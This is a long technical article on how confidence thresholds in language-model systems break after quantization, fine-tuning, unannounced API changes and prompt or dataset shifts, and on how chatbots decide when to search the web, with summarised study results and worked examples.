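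Temperature scaling can lower an inflated confidence score, but it keeps the options in the same order, so it can't restore an answer that compression has flipped. Flips are most likely where the original model was nearly undecided. In one analysis, the top option stays on top if compression changes every option's raw score by less than half the original gap between the top two.

Their method, Doubt-Preserving Quantization, changes only the sample texts that GPTQ uses:

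1. The original model scores a pool of questions.
2. Each question gets a doubt score of 1 minus the difference between the two highest probabilities.
3. The most doubtful questions fill a chosen share of the sample, and ordinary texts fill the rest.
4. GPTQ runs as usual.

Across eight models, the best share of doubtful questions in the sample depended on what the operator wanted to preserve. A 75% share best preserved decisions about whether a passage contained an answer. Smaller shares and simpler selection rules did better on general multiple-choice questions.

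Preserving scores means matching the original model, including its mistakes. When doubtful questions made up half of the sample, calibration was worse than the original's in 58% of the combinations of model and dataset, the same share as with ordinary Wikipedia text. When they made up 75%, it was worse in 62.5%. The method may make an old threshold more likely to carry over, but it doesn't make the scores better calibrated.

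### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, also changes a model's scores. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned five models on one task after another and measured how a cut-off they had set beforehand performed. The cut-off discards unlikely options, as in the cascade that Dou and colleagues built, and it let the right option survive on about 90% of questions. Shihab and colleagues call this share coverage, but "survival rate" avoids confusion with the share of questions that a system answers itself.

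In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's survival rate fell from 92% to 61% while its accuracy changed by no more than three points. Across all five models and seven series of tasks, survival rate fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. In a cascade that returns the only surviving option, discarding the right one can leave a single wrong answer, which the gate then keeps.

Part of the contrast comes from tasks the models could barely do. After Pythia-1.4B had trained on the sentiment of film reviews, its survival rate on an unrelated task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, dropped from 87% to 34%. Accuracy on that task changed by only two points, but it had started at 30% with three possible labels, no better than guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose.

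Shihab and colleagues derive a bound that separates a change in the model from a change in the questions:

shortfall in survival rate ≤ M × L × d + TV

Here d is the distance between the old and new models, L is the most any score can change per unit of distance, and M is the highest concentration of scores near the cut-off. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the mix of questions has changed.

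In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, a band 0.05 wide contained 30% of the scores, so M was 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. Multiplying M by the score change of 0.05 gives 0.30, the share of questions that crossed the threshold. If the band had contained only 2% of the scores, the same shift would have moved 20 questions across the threshold instead of 300.

L is hard to determine for a real network, so the bound isn't much use for forecasting. But the proof suggests a practical test, which is to run the new model on the old questions. Any change in the results comes from the model, and any further change when the new model is run on current questions comes from the questions.

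The data fit this account, though less strongly than they appear to. The largest gap between the old and new score distributions explained 89% of the variation in survival-rate changes, compared with 18% for changes in accuracy. A close relationship with the largest gap is partly built in, because the change in survival rate is the gap between the same two distributions at the cut-off.

Methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks didn't solve the problem. With the best one, which mixed 5% of the old training examples into later training, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but the survival rate still fell by 22.8 points.

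### When a hosted model changes without notice

An operator who fine-tunes or compresses a model at least knows when to check the threshold. Many developers instead use a model hosted by a provider. The provider can retrain or quantize that model, change its hidden instructions or move it to other hardware, all under the same name.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a cheap test for such changes. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different values each time, because the provider handles requests in varying batches and on different machines. The test therefore compares averages:

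1. Collect a group of replies at each of two times.
2. Average each token's log probability within each group.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences to get a statistic, S.
4. Shuffle the replies between the groups many times and recompute S each time. If few shuffles produce an S as large as the original one, the model has probably changed.

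The test distinguished 290 altered versions of five open models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions. The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning but was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

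Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (each a single model served by a single provider) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months, and 34 of these affected models with openly published weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The providers Lambda and Nebius declined to give details when asked, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

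Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), presents a method that needs only the model's output. The method searches for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so the reply varies even with random sampling switched off. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

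This method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of them, which the provider Together AI had announced in its changelog, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters. A developer who missed the notice would have kept using a threshold chosen for the old model.

Faults can have the same effect as deliberate updates. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone found the cause. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

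An alert from either test doesn't show whether a threshold still works. At one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens. A large change in the reply to "x" also doesn't show how far confidence on real questions has moved. The tests are most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive check.

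### Choosing the threshold again

The most direct repair is to choose a new threshold after each change. Shihab and colleagues set aside 200 labelled questions per task, never trained on them, and used them to set a new cut-off after every round of fine-tuning. This reduced the average loss in survival rate from 20.6 points to 1.5. On their hardest series of tasks with Llama-3 8B, they compared several alternatives:

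| Method | Loss in survival rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep the old cut-off | 33.1 |
| New cut-off from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One new cut-off for all tasks | 5.6 |
| New cut-off for each task, 50 labels | 4.8 |
| New cut-off for each task, 200 labels | 1.8 |
| New cut-off for each task, 1,000 labels | 0.6 |

One cut-off for all tasks is not enough because it guarantees only the average rate at which the right option survives. That average can be 90% even if the right option survives on 99% of one task's questions and 81% of another's.

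Whether the operator needs new labels depends on the kind of answer. For multiple-choice questions, the right option doesn't change when the model does, so the operator can reuse the same 200 labels and only has to run the new model. If people graded the old model's written answers, someone has to grade the new model's answers too, unless software can compare them with a reference answer.

Measuring rare errors also takes more labels. In the hint-giving assistant, 200 pauses that needed no hint would produce only about four false alarms at a 2% rate. Chance could make that one or eight, so the operator couldn't confidently tell a 0.5% rate from a 4% rate.

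If the model has become much worse at ranking the options, a new threshold still restores the survival rate, but it does so by letting more options through. A cascade that returns an answer only when a single option survives then has to escalate more questions. Operators should therefore check how well the model ranks the options and how often the cascade escalates, as well as the new threshold.

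Some checks need no labels. A jump in escalations from 20% to 50%, as in the earlier example, is a clear sign that the scores have shifted. If the questions are the same and the scores still rank them in the same order, choosing the threshold that restores the old escalation rate corrects for the shift. But stable scores are not enough to approve a change, because Qwen3-0.6B's average confidence barely changed when it was quantized to 4 bits, while its accuracy fell sharply.

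### What a fixed test set can miss

Software developers commonly rerun a fixed set of tests, called a regression set, after each change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends grouping these tests by risk and blocking an update if any group falls below its required standard, because a good average can hide a serious failure. In a small manual trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable between versions, but tasks requiring strictly formatted data often broke.

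The trial by Chishti and colleagues also shows how hard it is to interpret a single failure. A database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, which they took as a possible sign of an unannounced change. But some prompts passed on some runs and failed on others anyway, so randomness could explain the failure. They set their pass marks by intuition and describe how to choose pass marks and the number of repetitions as open problems.

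A regression set that checks only answers would miss the shift from 0.51 to 0.95 that Yang and colleagues describe. If the system has a gate, the set should also record each score and whether the gate kept the answer.

Proskurina and colleagues found that compression changed confidence most on questions where the original model had been unsure, which suggests rechecking the threshold with many questions near it. Khan and colleagues found that compression can also change which questions are vulnerable. They measured how often each question's answer changed when the options were reordered. For Qwen3-0.6B, the correlation between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions was only 0.20, compared with 0.64 for the larger Qwen3-1.7B. Even among the questions the small model had originally answered by the widest margin, 51% of pairs of orders led to different answers at 4 bits. A test set made up only of the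 old model's doubtful questions would have missed these new failures, so it should also include a random sample of the questions the old gate kept.

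## A threshold kept after the prompt or the questions change

A threshold can also stop working when the model stays the same but the questions change or a developer rewrites the prompt. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested both changes on gates that either answer or abstain, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each gate, they used a set of labelled questions to choose the lowest confidence threshold at which they could be 95% sure that no more than 10% of the kept answers were wrong.

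### An old threshold on a new dataset

In one test, the threshold came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The gate then ran on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options. With Llama-3.1-8B, the old threshold kept only 28.8% of the answers. Salem and colleagues also tried setting the threshold with labelled ARC questions, either alone or pooled with the MMLU-Pro ones:

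| Labelled ARC questions | Coverage, ARC labels only | Coverage, pooled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

The old labels helped when there were 50 or fewer new labels. With 100 or more, they made the gate abstain much more than necessary.

Twenty-five labels gave no coverage because they are too few to show that the error rate is below the 10% limit. If a gate keeps n labelled answers and all of them are right, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 11.3% for n = 25. Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 correct answers with no errors, getting it below 5% takes 59, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

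Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no ARC questions when their thresholds were set on MMLU-Pro. Both models got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro wrong, and no threshold met the 10% limit there, so neither model had a working threshold to transfer.

Results were even worse when thresholds were moved between two sets of open-ended questions. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on NQ Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, and used them on TriviaQA. The gate let no answers through under any strategy. They attribute this to differences between the datasets, but the gate also let none through when they set the threshold with 500 TriviaQA questions and no NQ data. More likely, no threshold met the limit on TriviaQA itself, because too many of the high-confidence answers were wrong.

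A gate that answers nothing never exceeds its error limit, so it looks perfect if only violations are counted. But its users get no answers, and in a cascade the operator pays for both the small model and the fallback on every question. The refusals can also be unnecessary. When Salem and colleagues set a threshold on hard questions and used it on easy ones, the gate refused virtually all of them, although the model would have got only 0.8% wrong if it had answered them all. Violation counts should therefore be reported together with coverage. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its full method never exceeded a 5% error limit on shifted data, but calls this result vacuous because the method answered between 0% and 1.4% of the questions.

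### A new prompt template

Salem and colleagues also kept the ARC questions and changed the prompt. They set a threshold with a default template, then used it with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one in formal academic language. This table compares the old threshold with a new one set for each template:

| Model | Template | Coverage, old → new threshold | Error rate among kept answers, old → new threshold |
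|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Default | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| | Reasoning | 67.4% → 36.0% | 20.3% → 6.7% |
| | Formal | 90.0% → 90.0% | 7.8% → 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Default | 72.9% | 7.7% |
| | Reasoning | 52.5% → 64.0% | 4.3% → 7.5% |
| | Formal | 81.2% → 76.0% | 9.9% → 7.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Default | 52.1% | 7.3% |
| | Reasoning | 35.4% → 46.0% | 4.8% → 7.1% |
| | Formal | 50.4% → 59.9% | 6.2% → 7.3% |

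The same reasoning template made the old threshold too lenient for Qwen and too strict for Llama and Gemma. In a cascade, a threshold that is too lenient leads to what Mitra and colleagues call overconfident acceptance, where the gate keeps an answer it should have escalated. One that is too strict leads to underconfident deferral, or needless escalation, where the gate escalates an answer it could have kept.

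Qwen's result is easier to misread. Out of 1,000 questions, the gate kept 869 answers with the default template, and about 63 of them were wrong. With the reasoning template, it kept only 674, but about 137 were wrong. An operator who watched only the share of refused questions would have concluded that the gate had become more cautious. Salem and colleagues explain that the reasoning template spread Qwen's probability over more options. That would account for the lower coverage, but lower scores alone would not raise the error rate. The answers that still passed the gate must also have been less accurate than answers with the same scores under the default template.

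Mitra and colleagues found a similarly misleading appearance of stability in their image cascade. On the sequences that degraded frame by frame, its predictions changed less often between frames, with a 67% drop for snow, fog and similar effects. But accuracy had also fallen and, as described earlier, fewer images were reaching the larger network.

Their results also show why an operator should check the fallback before adjusting the gate. With mild noise on images from ten categories, the larger network was still 17 points more accurate than the smaller one, and Mitra and colleagues estimate that poor escalation decisions lost about 19 points of recoverable accuracy. With severe noise on images from 100 categories, both networks were right less than 10% of the time, so no threshold could have helped. The images were small photographs with artificial damage, and the effects may be much larger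 or smaller for text.

### A different mix, or a different meaning

Two kinds of change can raise the error rate while the threshold stays the same. In this invented example, a gate keeps 1,000 answers in each case:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 800, of which 2% wrong | 200, of which 15% wrong | 16 + 30 = 46 (4.6%) |
| The mix changes | 300, of which 2% wrong | 700, of which 15% wrong | 6 + 105 = 111 (11.1%) |
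| The score's meaning changes | 800, of which 12% wrong | 200, of which 25% wrong | 96 + 50 = 146 (14.6%) |

When only the mix of easy and hard questions changes, the operator can reuse the old labels by counting the easy and hard questions in the new data and reweighting the old answers to match. Each old easy answer gets a weight of 300/800 = 0.375, and each old hard answer gets a weight of 700/200 = 3.5. The weighted number of errors is 16 × 0.375 + 30 × 3.5 = 111, which gives the new error count without labelling any new questions. The operator can then raise the threshold until the weighted error rate is acceptable. This method requires a way to tell easy questions from hard ones without knowing the answers, and enough hard questions in the old data.

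Reweighting doesn't help when the score's meaning changes. The mix is the same as before, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 4.6%, while the true rate is 14.6%. Detecting the difference requires labels from the new data.

Real changes usually combine the two. Reweighting the MMLU-Pro labels to resemble ARC raised Llama's coverage from 28.8% to 37.7%, about a fifth of the way to the 70.4% it reached with 500 ARC labels. The number of options may explain part of the remaining gap, since a probability of 0.5 for one option out of ten isn't the same evidence as 0.5 for one out of four.

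A recalibrated score has the same weakness. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, recalibrate token probabilities without labels. They ask a model each question twice and learn how often the two answers agree at each score. When the new questions came from the same dataset, this reduced the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069. When they fitted the recalibration on one mathematics dataset and used it on another, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw scores. Recalibration still improved the ECE when transferred between languages and between sets of factual questions, but an operator can't tell whether an old recalibration will help without checking.

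### The same answer after different instructions

A new prompt usually changes both the model's answers and its scores, so the two effects are hard to separate. Kim and Kang separated them by holding each answer fixed. The same answer scored far higher on average after the prompt that had produced it than after a bare question. The ranking also changed, with the average AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, so moving the threshold could not make the two sets of scores equivalent.

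The instruction affected the AUROC much more than the layout did. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply lowered it from 0.568 to 0.549. Then adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.722.

Kim and Kang also fitted a recalibration function in one context and applied it to the same answers in the other. They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a constant confidence score of 0.5 would get 0.25. The transferred function did worse than one fitted in the context where it was used in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. With isotonic regression, the average Brier score rose from 0.196 to about 0.32 in one direction and from 0.170 to about 0.32 in the other.

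They recommend setting a threshold in the context where the system will use it, and this also applies when a model checks answers from elsewhere. When scored under a given prompt, answers a model had produced with that prompt averaged 0.187 higher than answers it had given to the same questions under another prompt. A threshold set on a model's own answers would therefore be too strict for checking answers from elsewhere.

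### Rewording a request or changing the form of the reply

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether stated confidence survives a change of prompt. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways:

- **A number** from 0 to 100.
- **One of five labels**, from "certain" to "no idea".
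- **A choice to answer or pass**, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and a pass scores 0.

Ghosh and colleagues had set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship. The correlation was only 0.126 between the numbers and the labels, 0.247 between the labels and the choice to answer or pass, and −0.069 between the numbers and that choice.

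Under the scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive whenever p is above 2/3. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer. Yet the models stated confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, and passed on 26.8% of those same questions when they had the choice.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) found much more stability when only the instruction changed. It tested the same questions with ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". To measure robustness, it took the standard deviation of each question's confidence scores across the wordings that led to equivalent answers, subtracted it from 1, and averaged the results over the questions. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on a set of science questions and 0.98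 on PopQA.

One difference is that Xia and colleagues reworded a request, while Ghosh and colleagues changed what the model had to produce. The kind of change also helps to reconcile Xia and colleagues' results with those of Kim and Kang. Token probabilities had a robustness of 0.94 to 0.95 in the rewording test, but all ten instructions demanded a brief answer and nothing else. Kim and Kang found the biggest improvement in ranking when they added that demand to a prompt that lacked it.

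The other difference is the measure. Suppose a model states its confidence in four answers under two wordings:

| Answer | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 98% |
| B | 96% | 97% |
| C | 97% | 96% |
| D | 98% | 95% |

The average standard deviation is one percentage point, so the robustness is 0.99. But the order has reversed, so the rank correlation is −1. A gate with a threshold of 97% would keep C and D under the first wording and A and B under the second. A score can be almost constant, and therefore very robust by this measure, but still be an unreliable basis for a gate. Xia and colleagues recognize this problem and also measured whether scores respond to the content of an answer. They found that stated confidence hardly changed when a model gave an answer with a different meaning.

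The scores in both studies may therefore be crowded near the top of the scale. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 30 models in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* and found that scores crowded this way carry little information about individual questions. Prompt changes mostly altered the distribution of stated confidence. Adding remarks that expressed an attitude, such as approval or criticism, inflated stated confidence without bringing it closer to the models' token probabilities. A developer who adds a sentence to improve a chatbot's tone could therefore push more answers over a fixed threshold.

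### What a guarantee assumes

The 10% limit that Salem and colleagues used comes from conformal risk control, a family of methods that turn labelled examples into a statistical guarantee. The guarantee assumes that new questions are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that any order of the combined set is equally likely. A new prompt or a new group of users breaks this assumption.

Even without any shift, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method is supposed to let that happen in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labelled questions, about 586. Choosing the most lenient passing threshold from 100 candidates probably contributed, because each candidate is another chance to pass by luck. Saeed and colleagues avoid this problem by testing candidates from strictest to most lenient and stopping at the first failure.

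No method can extend the guarantee to every change, because two sets of new questions can produce identical confidence scores even if the model is right on one and wrong on the other. Distinguishing them requires labels. Labelled examples from the new setting are therefore the most dependable remedy, and a few hundred were enough in the ARC and template tests. Labelling errors can reduce coverage, however. When Salem and colleagues deliberately reversed 5% of the labels, Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% reversed it fell to 8.5%. The error rate stayed within the limit because the gate abstained more.

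### A threshold for each group

Setting a separate threshold for each group of questions protects against a change in the mix of groups. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a mix in which half were hard. With a single threshold, Qwen exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials and Llama in 32%. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded the limit in any trial.

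They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which partly builds the failure into the test. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials across the three models, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

Much of this protection comes from answering fewer questions. Their full method, which also combines groups in a hierarchy, reduced Qwen's coverage on the original mix from 84.9% to 47.8%. When they set a single threshold to give the same coverage, it protected the groups about as well as the full method in five of six comparisons. But they could choose that threshold only because they already knew the group method's coverage.

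### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares incoming data with a reference sample and warns the operator if they differ. Saeed and colleagues tested several alarms on models that choose from a list of options, such as the possible reasons for a bank customer's message.

One alarm measured how far each input's embedding was from a set of familiar reference examples, and the system applied a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs. This made little difference, because distance from the reference examples predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.54. How familiar a question looks is a poor guide to how hard it is.

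Changing the confidence score helped more. When the score was the highest option probability, the smaller model exceeded a 10% error limit in 15 of 27 tests on shifted data. With a learned score that also used the number of options, that probability's lead over the second-highest and the spread of the probabilities, it exceeded the limit in 5. Coverage fell only from 43.4% to 37.9%. The larger model's failures fell from 5 to 3.

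Another alarm counts the model's predicted labels. Suppose news articles normally divide equally among four topics, so a window of 50 articles should contain about 12.5 on each. If the model instead predicts 30, 10, 5 and 5, the chi-squared statistic, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected, is 34. By chance alone, it would exceed 7.8 in only 5% of windows. This test detected 95% to 99% of the shifts in topic frequency that alarms based on confidence or embeddings missed. A model's confidence scores can be as high for sport as for business, so they may not change when the mix of topics does.

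An alarm is only a reason to collect labels, because a shift doesn't always cause errors. The smaller model was more accurate on the news articles with altered topic frequencies than on its original mix of tasks. Many errors can also occur without any visible change in the input text. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, every possible answer was wrong, but their gate still answered about 60% of the questions.

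## Chatbots that decide for themselves whether to search the web

In the systems described so far, a developer could usually read the confidence score and choose the threshold. A chatbot with built-in web search exposes neither. The model either answers a question directly or searches first. If it skips a search it needed, its wrong answer goes to the user unchecked, much as a confident error in a cascade never reaches the fallback.

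### A gate inside the model

Models do seem to apply something like a threshold to their own confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded how much probability each model put on its choice. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer, and fitted this curve:

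chance of declining = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so the implicit threshold is the confidence at which the sum in brackets is zero. With invented values of b₀ = 3 and b₁ = −6, and difficulty left out, the threshold would be 0.5. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the other explanations they tested. They also altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Raising its confidence this way made it decline less often and lowering it made it decline more often, so the confidence signal influences the decision. This experiment didn't test whether the same signal controls searching.

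Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users' conversations to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

Providers give their chatbots hidden instructions on when to search, and these explain part of the difference. Amani and colleagues swapped the instructions of two OpenAI models. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched for 478 prompts instead of 634. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 169 instead of 140. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions, so a developer who replaces the model and keeps the instructions may get very different search behavior, as with the fixed thresholds in the hint-giving assistant.

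### Old facts and fresh facts

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested whether GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 search when they need to. A later revision of the study includes runs dated August 2026. The models could search at most twice per question, and nothing in the prompt encouraged them to search.

The first set has 783 questions about facts tied to a date before the models' training ended, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. A model could in principle answer all of these from memory. The second set has 288 questions about the present, such as who currently runs an organisation. The answer to each had changed since training, so a model has to search. For comparison, Kale ran the second set through an external pipeline that used Google Search.

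| Model | Old facts, no search | Old facts, search available | Fresh facts, search available | Fresh facts, external pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Search raised accuracy on old facts by about 33 percentage points for the two smaller models and about 14 for the two larger ones, which were already more accurate without it. On fresh facts, every model did much worse with its own search tool than with the external pipeline.

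The figures in the rows for the two smaller models probably date from 2025 rather than 2026. They are identical to those in the November 2025 version, and live web searches run nine months apart would be very unlikely to give exactly the same results.

### The searches that never happened

For the smaller models, accuracy on old facts depended on how often the model had searched:

| Model | No search | One search | Two searches |
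|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.3% | 85.7% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | 77.7% | 35.1% |

GPT-5-mini was nearly always right when it skipped the search, but about one in five of the answers Haiku gave without searching was wrong, and nothing checked those answers.

The published totals allow an estimate of how many there were. Haiku made 738 searches over 783 questions and was right on 74.7% of them. If n₀, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions with no, one and two searches, then

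n₀ + n₁ + n₂ = 783

n₁ + 2n₂ = 738

0.786n₀ + 0.777n₁ + 0.351n₂ = 0.747 × 783

The solution is about 103 questions with no search, 622 with one and 58 with two. So Haiku gave roughly 22 wrong answers without searching, out of about 198 wrong answers in all. Most of its errors came after a search. (The same equations have no possible solution for GPT-5-mini, so at least one of its published figures must be slightly off.)

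Missed searches hurt accuracy more on fresh facts. GPT-5-mini skipped the search on 36 of the 288 questions and Haiku on 26, and all of those answers were wrong. They make up about 40% of GPT-5-mini's errors on this set and 23% of Haiku's. GPT-5-mini assessed its own knowledge more accurately than Haiku on old facts, yet it missed more of the searches it needed here. One likely reason is that these answers were right when the model learned them. High confidence in an outdated fact can accurately reflect the training data, so a gate that depends on confidence can't detect that the fact has changed.

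### Why the number of searches misleads

The three columns in the table of searches describe different questions, because a model tends to skip the search on easy questions and search twice on hard ones. Answers that followed a search are worse mostly because the questions were harder, not because searching made the answers worse.

Haiku's totals show how large this effect is. Without search, it got 41.4% of all 783 questions right, or about 324. If it gave the same answers to the 103 questions it didn't search for, with about 81 right, then it got only about 243 of the other 680 right from memory, or 36%. With search, it got about 74% of those 680 right. Searching roughly doubled its accuracy on them, though it still did slightly worse on them than on the questions it didn't search for.

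Amani and colleagues measured this directly by rerunning the searched prompts with search switched off. A language model graded the factuality of each response on a scale up to 5:

| Model | Searched prompts, with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it didn't search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
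| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

The first two columns cover the same prompts, and comparing them shows that search clearly helped three of the models. Comparing the first and last columns would suggest that search harms every model, but those columns cover different prompts. Sonnet searched most often and scored slightly lower on factuality with search than without, although its answers became more complete. The grades are rough, because the grading model came within one point of human graders only 67% to 77% of the time. Differences of half a point or more on hundreds of prompts are still hard to dismiss, but Sonnet's small loss could reflect bias in the grading model.

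### Confidence before and after a search

Kale also asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 1. Kale used the answers given without search to simulate a gate outside the model that triggers a search only if stated confidence falls below a threshold, and ran the simulation at a range of thresholds.

This gate was more accurate than searching on the same number of randomly chosen questions. Its accuracy peaked well before it searched on every question, so some searches must have replaced right answers with wrong ones. This was rare, but slightly more common when the model had been confident. Kale chose and tested the thresholds on the same questions, so the peak is probably a little too high. A perfect gate, which searches only when that leads to a right answer, did better still.

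With search available, all four models answered more old-fact questions correctly, but their calibration got worse. Higher accuracy alone would have narrowed the gap between an overconfident model's stated confidence and its accuracy. However, confidence also rose, even when the search hadn't settled the question. Retrieved passages can raise a model's confidence whether or not they contain the answer.

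A threshold based on the confidence a chatbot states before a search could therefore let through too many errors afterwards. This is another reason to follow Kim and Kang's advice and set the threshold in the context where the system will use it. Kale recommends adding other evidence at that point, such as whether several sources agree and how good the cited pages are.

### Why a second search rarely rescues the first

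Haiku got only about a third of the old-fact questions right after two searches. Selection accounts for part of this, since a model often searches again because the first attempt failed. But a second search can help only if it fixes whatever went wrong in the first, and Kale's examples show how an error can persist:

- **A bad query.** Asked who led the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO" and found a later chief executive. Another search without the year would probably find the same person.
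- **A bad source.** Asked about the president of Mozambique in 1996, a model included the year in its query but relied on a newspaper article from 1975 about the country's first president.
- **A misread source.** Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, a model opened a list of host cities that included Paris in 2024 and answered Tokyo.

Most failures were of the first two kinds, but the classification favours early causes because annotators assigned each error to the earliest problem that could explain it. The exact shares are also doubtful, because Kale reports sampling 150 wrong answers per model from the old-fact questions, while the study's own accuracy figures imply that three of the four models made fewer than 150 errors there. The comparison with Google Search, in which the same models gained 19 to 25 points from the external pipeline, is better evidence that the right information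 was available. Some of that gain came from always searching, but the models had skipped too few searches to explain all of it.

Because of the limit of two searches, the finding may also not extend to harder research. Kale chose questions that a single good query should answer, so two attempts ought to be enough for them. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose most with the first search but didn't peak until about seven, and costs kept rising after that.

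### How far gates are from an ideal trigger

Developers who run their own retrieval system can build a gate outside the model to decide when to search, and measure which needed searches it misses. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Of these, 27 were general measures of uncertainty, such as how spread out the token probabilities are or how much repeated answers differ, and the other eight were purpose-built systems.

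A follow-up by largely the same team, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, reports what an ideal trigger would achieve on the same questions. This trigger retrieves exactly when the model's own answer is wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the fourth column uses whichever uncertainty measure did best on each dataset:

| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best uncertainty gate | Ideal trigger |
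|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 60.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 16.4 |

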